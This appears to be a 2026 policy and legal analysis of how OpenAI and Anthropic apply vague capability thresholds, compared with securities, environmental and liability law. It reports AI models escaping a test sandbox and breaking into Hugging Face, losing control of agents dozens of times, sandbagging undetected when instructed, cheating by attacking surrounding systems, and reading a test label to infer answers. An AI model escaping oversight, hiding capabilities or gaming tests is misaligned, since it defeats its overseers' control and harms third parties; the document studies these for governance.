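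On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold in the April 2025 framework, which was still in force. Under the framework's full definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

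The evidence came from several tests of increasing difficulty. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI put little trust in this result because the model might have seen the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, Sol, and discovered two flaws during the test that nobody had reported.

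Experts then gave Astra harder targets. It found a way to run commands on a computer whose browser had merely opened a web file, and it combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. The outside firm Irregular also tested the model.

OpenAI judged that all this together met the definition. It could have argued that the results it described, which cover a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, did not amount to "many" critical systems. Instead it read "many" broadly, although that reading was more burdensome for it. Managers who judged their own accounting errors often interpreted vague terms in their own favor.

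The consequences for OpenAI were moderate, however. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after calling it Critical and 27 days after first saying that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI decided that its safeguards did.

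OpenAI let anyone use Astra, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Monitors watched the model whenever it used tools and could halt a task. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

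In tests with prompts designed to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

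OpenAI also reported that when researchers instructed Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. The company had no evidence that Astra did this without instructions. Even so, a finding that a model is below a threshold is less secure than a finding that it is above, because a model can hide a skill but can't fake a working attack on a browser.

OpenAI made such a "below" finding about Astra in biology. It used four tests for the Critical level, all built on laboratory data, and Astra fell short on each:

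| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | "Indicative" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered viral shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The thresholds are less precise than their decimals suggest. OpenAI wrote that setting them was difficult for three of the four tests, and that it had relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, and OpenAI expects to change the methods and the thresholds. It had just retired two older tests. In one of them, the models were not supposed to know that each question had only one correct answer, but some unfinished versions of the model had worked this out from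 a label in the test's software that included the words "single_true".

### METR agrees with Anthropic, for other reasons

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its three main arguments for the new rating were that its models probably lacked strong abilities that they could hide from the company, that they were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm if something went wrong.

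Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight because they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

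Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the first argument, that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose.

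Reviewers can accept a rating while rejecting much of the argument for it, partly because the field has no agreed way to make that argument. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on such tests.

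How long a "low" risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. If alignment training and monitoring kept the risk low, the rating might also hold for the next, more capable model. If the models' limited ability kept it low, Anthropic would have to establish the rating again each time its models improved. The report covered models up to 15 July 2026, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 before METR's review appeared on 20 October.

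## Who can challenge an AI company's reading of its own threshold?

METR can publish its objections to a risk report, but it cannot make Anthropic change a rating or delay a release. Before 2026, an outsider who thought an AI company had misread its own threshold could do little more than complain in public. Since January 2026, a California law has let the state's attorney general sue a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework. By September, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law at least three times. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

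### How voluntary policies acquired legal force

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which dealt with models that pose an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a law based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do. SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds.

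SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses thresholds to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses what the framework requires but must then follow it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that has accused OpenAI: "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

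The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether a 1% chance that a model will kill 60 people is a "material" risk.

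The word "material" determines both when a developer has misled the public and when it must explain a change to its framework. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer makes the initial judgment about which changes are material, so it may decide that a change it calls a "clarification" needs no justification.

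Only the attorney general can sue to collect penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The office has had to build the expertise to do so. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model, after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

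| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | in force since January 2026 | due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | attorney general | attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | depends on the type of incident |
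| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require more safeguards or restrict a model's sale, so it can reject a company's view of what is safe enough. California's attorney general, when enforcing a framework under SB 53, has to start from what the company wrote.

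### Did "High" require safeguards against misalignment?

The first accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High for cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the model had passed the preset mark on each of the company's three cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High. The card describes the rating as "activating the associated safeguards".

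The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out one of those safeguards, the protections against misalignment, which in this case could mean a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the Preparedness Framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring these protections for a High model only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

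OpenAI's framework lists the risks of each threshold in one column of a table and the safeguards in the next. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The condition that OpenAI relied on is in the risks column. There, the framework describes the danger that malicious users could carry out far more attacks, and the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring and its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests models. It describes the second danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

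On the wording alone, the Midas Project's reading is better than OpenAI's because it needs no condition from another column. The framework generally states limits on a safeguard in the safeguards column, as with "for external deployment". OpenAI's reading does make sense of the layout, though. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader can reasonably match each safeguard to the risk it reduces. Protections against misalignment match the second danger, which a model without long-range autonomy does not pose.

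A second table in the framework partly supports each side. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any of the areas OpenAI tracks. That sentence covers GPT-5.3-Codex when read alone, but its placement in that row may limit it to models that also have long-range autonomy.

Even if the Midas Project reads the safeguard correctly, OpenAI's critics would have to show how widely the company's own staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, which outsiders usually cannot see. The safeguard applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so releasing the model to customers would not by itself trigger it.

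OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It rated the model High because it could not rule the capability out. For autonomy, it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability, though it admitted having no definitive way to measure it. If OpenAI had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to autonomy as well, the model might have needed the safeguards even on the company's own reading.

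The two abilities also overlap. The framework defines long-range autonomy as carrying out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyberattacks from end to end. OpenAI could answer that its simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and that a real attack would take more persistence and perhaps the ability to trick people. This distinction is fair, but OpenAI could not measure it reliably.

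Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the disputed text that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the case as an example of "evading the rules". OpenAI put its clarification in the system card and did not change the framework. SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its framework but does not mention new interpretations of the old text, so a company can narrow a safeguard by clarifying the text instead of changing it.

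The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not say whether it was investigating.

### "All severity levels" and "hardened"

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several safety experts thought the models had met OpenAI's definition of Critical. If so, OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

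A model can be Critical in either of two ways. The break-in fits the second better than the first:

| Wording in the framework | Evidence from the break-in |
|---|---|
| **First way:** zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" | the models exploited at least one zero-day, a flaw nobody had reported, but it is unclear how severe the flaws were |
| "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | the models compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
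| "without human intervention" | yes |
| **Second way:** "novel strategies for cyberattacks" | probably, since the framework gives new zero-days as an example of novelty |
| "against hardened targets" | open to dispute |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | probably, since the models had a security test to pass and chose the attack themselves |

Johnston thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but saw that "all severity levels" left room for doubt. A model might have to find a flaw in the kernel, the core of an operating system, and such a flaw would give an attacker deep control over a computer. Read literally, the phrase requires proof at every level, including trivial flaws. A more sensible reading is that the model can find flaws up to and including the most severe. Even then, one break-in could hardly prove that a model can do this in "many" systems, so a company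 that relied on real attacks for proof would have to wait for several.

The second way contains neither "all" nor "many", so the argument there depends mostly on "hardened". The High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and the Critical one to "hardened targets", so the word "reasonably" marks part of the boundary between OpenAI's two levels. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card hints at the intended meaning. It says the company's simulated networks were not a hardened target, which would have defences and monitoring that could disrupt a model if they discovered it.

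Hugging Face had some monitoring, since it noticed the attack before OpenAI did, but the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. After any successful attack, a company could argue that the target cannot have been very hardened because the attack succeeded. To avoid that circular argument, someone has to judge the defences as they stood before the attack, and the target's owner may be the only one who knows what they were.

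OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the definition. A spokesperson called the break-in "an unprecedented incident" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI partly answered in August, when it began to treat another model, Astra, as Critical.

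Under the table's wording, OpenAI must halt development only until it has "specified" the safeguards, whereas Calvin understood the promise to mean that they must be in place first. Another part of the framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. On a strict reading, then, OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard, but would have to apply the safeguards as development continued.

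The break-in also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had avoided the misalignment safeguards by saying GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. Under OpenAI's narrow reading, the duty depended on an ability its models were likely to acquire within months.

### A promise in two documents

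In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but in July called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. Its top tier for cyberattacks matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but the consequences differ. Under the new framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the section on safeguards contains no promise to halt development.

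The newer document also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases" that involve getting around oversight. So even if the critics were right about Critical, OpenAI could argue that continuing development did not violate SB 53. The state could reply that OpenAI itself says the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". It could also argue that an empty promise to halt would be a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

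In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by having SB 53 require companies to monitor for serious incidents while they train and test new models. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that powerful models may need the safeguards anyway.

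The Midas Project's September accusation concerned the newer document, whose risk tiers cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattack. OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. It had tested both models under the Preparedness Framework, and the group pointed out that this framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with the law.

OpenAI has some defense on this point, because in the document it promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment when it releases a model, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades control. Anyone can check whether a system card contains such a summary without access to OpenAI's staff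 or systems, so this accusation is easier to test than the arguments over "hardened" or "in conjunction with".

### California sues over the break-in

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

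The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53, and the opening argument mentions neither SB 53 nor any capability threshold. The argument alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which made the company's public assurances about safety misleading. The state can win on that theory without proving that a model was High or Critical. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and breaking another statute can count as unlawful.

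The older laws may also offer more. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money the company improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. There are two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so 200 violations by both would cost

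200 × 2 × $2,500 = $1 million,

the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total therefore depends on how the court counts. A handful of misleading statements would cost OpenAI almost nothing, while one violation for each of a million customers would cost $5 billion.

The public nuisance claim also has a vague threshold, since California courts ask whether the interference with the public's rights is "substantial and unreasonable". The court decides whether OpenAI's conduct meets that test, whereas OpenAI itself decides whether its own thresholds have been met.

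OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. His first point may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was not unreasonable by the industry's standards. It does not answer the claim of deception, because other companies' problems do not affect whether OpenAI's assurances were true.

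OpenAI's position on "hardened" could help California. If OpenAI says that its test environment was easy to escape, it weakens the break-in as evidence that the models were Critical but supports California's claim that the environment was flawed. The more capable the models were, the less their escape proves about the quality of the environment, though California can answer that OpenAI knew how capable they were.

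The attorney general can also demand evidence that critics such as the Midas Project never see. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Even so, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the suit survives the early stages, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more.

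The case has barely begun. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026), published a week after the filing, describes only Bonta's explanation for suing. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI may not formally respond before mid-December. It can then ask the judge to dismiss the suit, as companies do in securities cases.

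Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too, although they cannot collect civil penalties. In the same month four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the companies' own warnings that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and argues that they have no realistic plan to prevent one. Since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. Under a 2023 decision of the state's Supreme Court, an advocacy group can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it spent staff time countering the practice it is challenging, but the companies will probably contest the point.

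### Can investors challenge a threshold decision?

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The nonprofits quote a 10 November amendment in which the company warned investors about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". It wrote that the harm could be so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue the company if its registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. Unlike plaintiffs under Rule 10b-5, they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The statutory protection for forecasts also does not cover initial public offerings. A misleading statement about a capability threshold would therefore be riskier for Anthropic in an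 IPO registration statement than in a blog post.

Whether a crossed threshold is material to investors depends largely on what it would cost or earn the company. Suppose that a new model should bring in 40% of next year's revenue, and that crossing a threshold has a 30% chance of delaying its release by three months. The delay would cost a quarter of the model's revenue, so the expected loss is

0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.03, or 3% of the year's revenue.

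A reasonable investor might well want to know that. If the same threshold required only better record-keeping, the loss might be too small to matter to investors, even if the danger to the public was just as great.

Crossing a threshold can also be good news for investors. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, it was telling investors that it expected much faster progress. A company selling shares has reason to exaggerate an ability like this and to play down one that would require expensive safeguards.

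A statement that a model is below a threshold is usually an opinion, because the company has to interpret words such as "significantly help". Under *Omnicare*, a Section 11 case, a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis. If Anthropic wrote that it believed a model was below its weapons threshold but omitted that its own testers considered the results inconclusive, investors could argue that they had taken the statement to rest on firmer evidence. They could also object if the company warned that a model "could" cross a threshold after deciding that one already had.

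Vague wording would make investor lawsuits harder to win, since investors would have to show that the company's reading was insincere or that it had omitted something important. Investors also generally need to have suffered a loss, so if a company concealed that a model had crossed a weapons threshold, they would have little to sue over until the news came out and the shares fell.

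## What does the legal record predict for AI thresholds, and where does the comparison fail?

Five patterns recur in how securities law, NEPA and the medical device rules have handled vague thresholds. If AI thresholds work the same way, these patterns should also appear in AI companies' decisions since 2023, and most do, at least in part. The match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because anyone drawing up such a list in late 2026 already knows the AI decisions.

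| Prediction from the legal record | AI record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The first decision by the party bound by the threshold usually stands | borne out |
| Deciders stay below a line that is costly to cross, and cross early when crossing is cheap | partly borne out |
| Informal numbers and examples fill in the vague word | partly borne out |
| Large shifts come from rewritten text or changed review | partly borne out (text yes, review untested) |
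| Disputes turn on the written record more than on the underlying fact | borne out |

### The first decision usually stands

Most decisions about vague thresholds never meet a challenger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* discusses a study of 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013, which found that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found that agencies won about 80% of the challenges that reached an appeals court. Together these figures suggest that out of 2,250 decisions, five go to court and one loses:

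2,250 × (1/450) × 0.20 = 1.

The result is rough because the two figures come from different sets of cases, but other fields look similar. The SEC's staff challenged only about 16% of companies' explanations for calling an accounting error immaterial, and the FDA seldom hears about device studies that a review board has approved as low-risk.

AI companies' first decisions have stood too. Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's criticism, and OpenAI kept its reading of its own framework after the Midas Project's complaint. But agencies that end up in court in NEPA cases usually win because a judge has examined their reasons and deferred to them, whereas no court or regulator appears to have ruled yet on an AI company's finding about a capability threshold.

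### Costly lines and cheap ones

Managers often called an accounting error immaterial when the alternative was to disown their accounts, but many reported a cyberattack under the "material" heading before they knew how bad it was. A simple model, devised for this comparison and not taken from the literature, shows how one kind of decider could do both. Let *q* be the chance that someone successfully challenges a decision *not* to declare a threshold crossed, *L* the decider's loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of the duty that the threshold triggers. The decider declares the threshold crossed when

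*qL* > *C*.

If *q* is 5% and *L* is 100, the expected loss from staying silent is 5. The decider accepts a duty that costs 2 and avoids one that costs 10, even if the facts are equally clear in both cases. The chance of a successful challenge would have to rise above 10%, or the loss above 200, to make the costlier duty worth accepting.

The model treats *q* as fixed, but a decider can lower it by behaving better. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what follows when the law uses words such as "reasonable" or "substantial" and people must guess where a court will draw the line. Someone who might escape liability has less reason to be careful. But each extra precaution also reduces the chance of having to pay at all, which is a reason to be more careful than the law intends. Let *F* be the chance of liability at the level of risk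 that is best for society, and *H* the harm at that level, which a liable party must pay in full. If taking slightly more risk adds Δ*H* to the harm and Δ*F* to the chance of liability, people will take too much risk when

(1 − *F*) × Δ*H* > Δ*F* × *H*,

and too little when the inequality runs the other way. Suppose that *F* is 50%, *H* is 100 and Δ*H* is 2, so that the left side is 1. If the extra risk raises the chance of liability by three percentage points, the right side is 3 and people are too cautious. If it raises the chance by only half a point, the right side is 0.5 and they are too careless.

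This effect makes half-measures attractive. Suppose the decider facing a duty that costs 10 can instead spend 2 on a partial precaution that cuts *q* from 5% to 1%. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3, compared with 5 for doing nothing and 10 for the full duty. Federal agencies do something like this when they write a long environmental assessment to avoid a full impact statement. Anthropic did something similar when it wrote a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 while finding the model below the threshold.

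The AI record supports the prediction well for inexpensive precautions. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted safeguards against biological misuse without proof that their models needed them, and Anthropic said the cost was reasonable.

The best evidence on thresholds with burdensome consequences comes from an insider, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) explains that if the company had declared that a model had crossed its next weapons threshold or its highest threshold for AI research, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down, potentially for years, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. Karnofsky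 was arguing for the removal of these requirements, so he had a reason to stress their faults. But admitting that the company's risk assessments were under this kind of pressure does not make Anthropic look good, which makes his account more believable.

Karnofsky also predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome conclusion no longer carried such heavy consequences. According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the February 2026 rewrite and promised that at the automated-research threshold it would pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, which it describes as "no hard commitments". Nine months later it announced that it had met the threshold. The model predicts this sequence when *C* falls, but Anthropic's AI systems had also become much more capable, so the fall in *C* may not explain the announcement.

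OpenAI's decision to call Astra Critical is the main evidence against the prediction. But the decision turned out to be only a moderate setback, because OpenAI could still release the model less than a month after first saying it might be Critical. Denying that it was Critical would also have been hard to defend so soon after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. The evidence would be much stronger if a company had declared a threshold crossed and then had to keep its best model off the market for a year, but no company has done so.

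The model has a more basic problem with AI, which is that the legal risk has been too small to explain what companies did. California's law was not yet in force when Anthropic and OpenAI took their precautions in 2025, so *qL* was close to zero. Even under that law, a 5% chance of the maximum penalty for one violation has an expected cost of $50,000, a trivial sum next to the cost of delaying a leading model. The model leaves out conscience, reputation and fear of the harm itself. If *M* stands for the weight of these motives, the condition becomes

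*qL* + *M* > *C*.

With *q* at zero and *M* at 3, a company still accepts the duty costing 2 and avoids the one costing 10. Karnofsky's account of life inside Anthropic suggests *M* is real. He thinks embarrassment for the company, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews still give staff a strong incentive to meet safety goals. But nobody can measure *M* from outside, so the model predicts only that declarations become rarer as the duty becomes more expensive.

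### Numbers, examples and rewritten text

People who have to apply a vague word soon look for a more specific standard. Accountants adopted 5% of profit as a threshold, courts dismissed claims over errors of 1% or 2%, and the FDA published lists of devices. Similarly, OpenAI sets indicative scores for its tests and requires extra monitoring for models "at Sol capability and above", and Anthropic describes the size and training of a hypothetical weapons team in footnotes.

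None of these has become as settled as the accountants' 5%. A 5% error in profit means much the same in 2026 as it did in 1999, but a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones may stop doing so within months. Accountants also share one rule of thumb, while each AI company has its own tests. Both companies now use test results to inform a broader judgment, so the numbers help them interpret "significantly" or "meaningful" but don't define either word.

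In law, the largest changes in what a threshold covers have usually followed a new text or a change in review. Agencies won a much larger share of NEPA appeals after the Supreme Court called for more deference to agencies in *Seven County*, and companies changed how they reported cyberattacks after an SEC official published a statement. For AI companies, new text has mattered most. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a model it judged "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, Fortune (2025) reported. It also said it might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

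Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was just as large. It dropped the commitment to pause and turned protection against theft by state-level attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI's analysts thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they were fairly positive about the rewrite overall.

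The other half of this prediction, about changed review, is untested because no reviewer with authority over AI thresholds has a record that could change. AI companies' practice has also shifted because the models improved, a reason that matters less in law. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattack in February 2026 and declared another Critical in September, under the same wording. The break-in at Hugging Face also led OpenAI to change how it monitored training before it revised its framework.

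### The record and the fact

According to the Congressional Research Service, judges who review an agency's decision generally look at its administrative record and ask whether its analysis was unreasonable or unsupported. They rarely measure effects such as noise or bird numbers themselves. In a 2025 natural gas case, which Danko and colleagues summarise, the D.C. Circuit held that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission did not have to say whether a project's greenhouse gas emissions were "significant", because it had analysed them thoroughly. Although courts now defer heavily, WilmerHale advises companies with projects under review to make sure the written record gives a clear reason for whatever the study leaves out.

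AI disputes have followed this pattern closely. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to read two columns of a table. METR agreed with Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment but rejected much of the reasoning behind it. The Midas Project's September accusation was about risk tiers that OpenAI had not published.

A written record can also influence people before any dispute arises. Karnofsky worked on the report that Anthropic prepared in 2025 to explain its new safeguards. Afterwards, when staff discussed exempting a customer from the filters or changing the filters, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thought this discouraged changes that increased risk but did not rule them out.

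Critics of AI companies concentrate on published documents partly because they cannot test an unreleased model themselves or watch how staff use it. If California's lawsuit gives the state access to OpenAI's internal records, facts about the model and its use may start to matter more.

### The cases that never reach court

Much of the legal evidence comes from lawsuits, which are an unrepresentative sample of disputes. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) sets out the classic argument for why. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee) explains Priest and Klein's model and reviews how well it has held up.

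Imagine all disputes of one kind placed along a line according to how badly the defendant behaved, with the legal standard at some point on the line. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and loses every case on the other. Both parties know where the standard is, but each can only estimate where their own case lies. They go to trial if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant, that is, if

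*P*<sub>plaintiff</sub> − *P*<sub>defendant</sub> > (trial costs − settlement costs) / damages,

where each *P* is that party's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the costs are those of both sides together. Suppose that the damages are $1 million, a trial would cost the two sides $300,000 and a settlement $100,000. The right side is then 0.20, so the parties settle unless their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points. Now take two disputes in which the parties disagree by the same amount about the facts, one standard deviation of the error in their estimates:

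| | Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff places the case exactly at the standard | 50% | 16% | 34 points | trial |
| Plaintiff places it far on the defendant's side | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points | settlement |

Trials therefore consist mainly of close cases. Priest and Klein concluded that, whatever the legal standard, plaintiffs would win about half of trials if both sides had equal stakes and could predict outcomes accurately. On this view, a win rate is not evidence of whether the standard is strict or lenient.

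Klerman and Lee report that most studies do not find a 50% win rate. Around two-thirds of American suits settle, whereas Priest and Klein had assumed that nearly all do. The core of Priest and Klein's argument has held up better, since cases that go to trial do usually differ from those that settle. In a study of medical malpractice claims, experts read the files and judged whether the doctor had made an error. Of the claims where they found an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those where they found none. Doctors who knew they were at fault may have settled, as later models predict when one side is better informed. One exception is a study of New York cases, which found little or no difference between trials and settlements.

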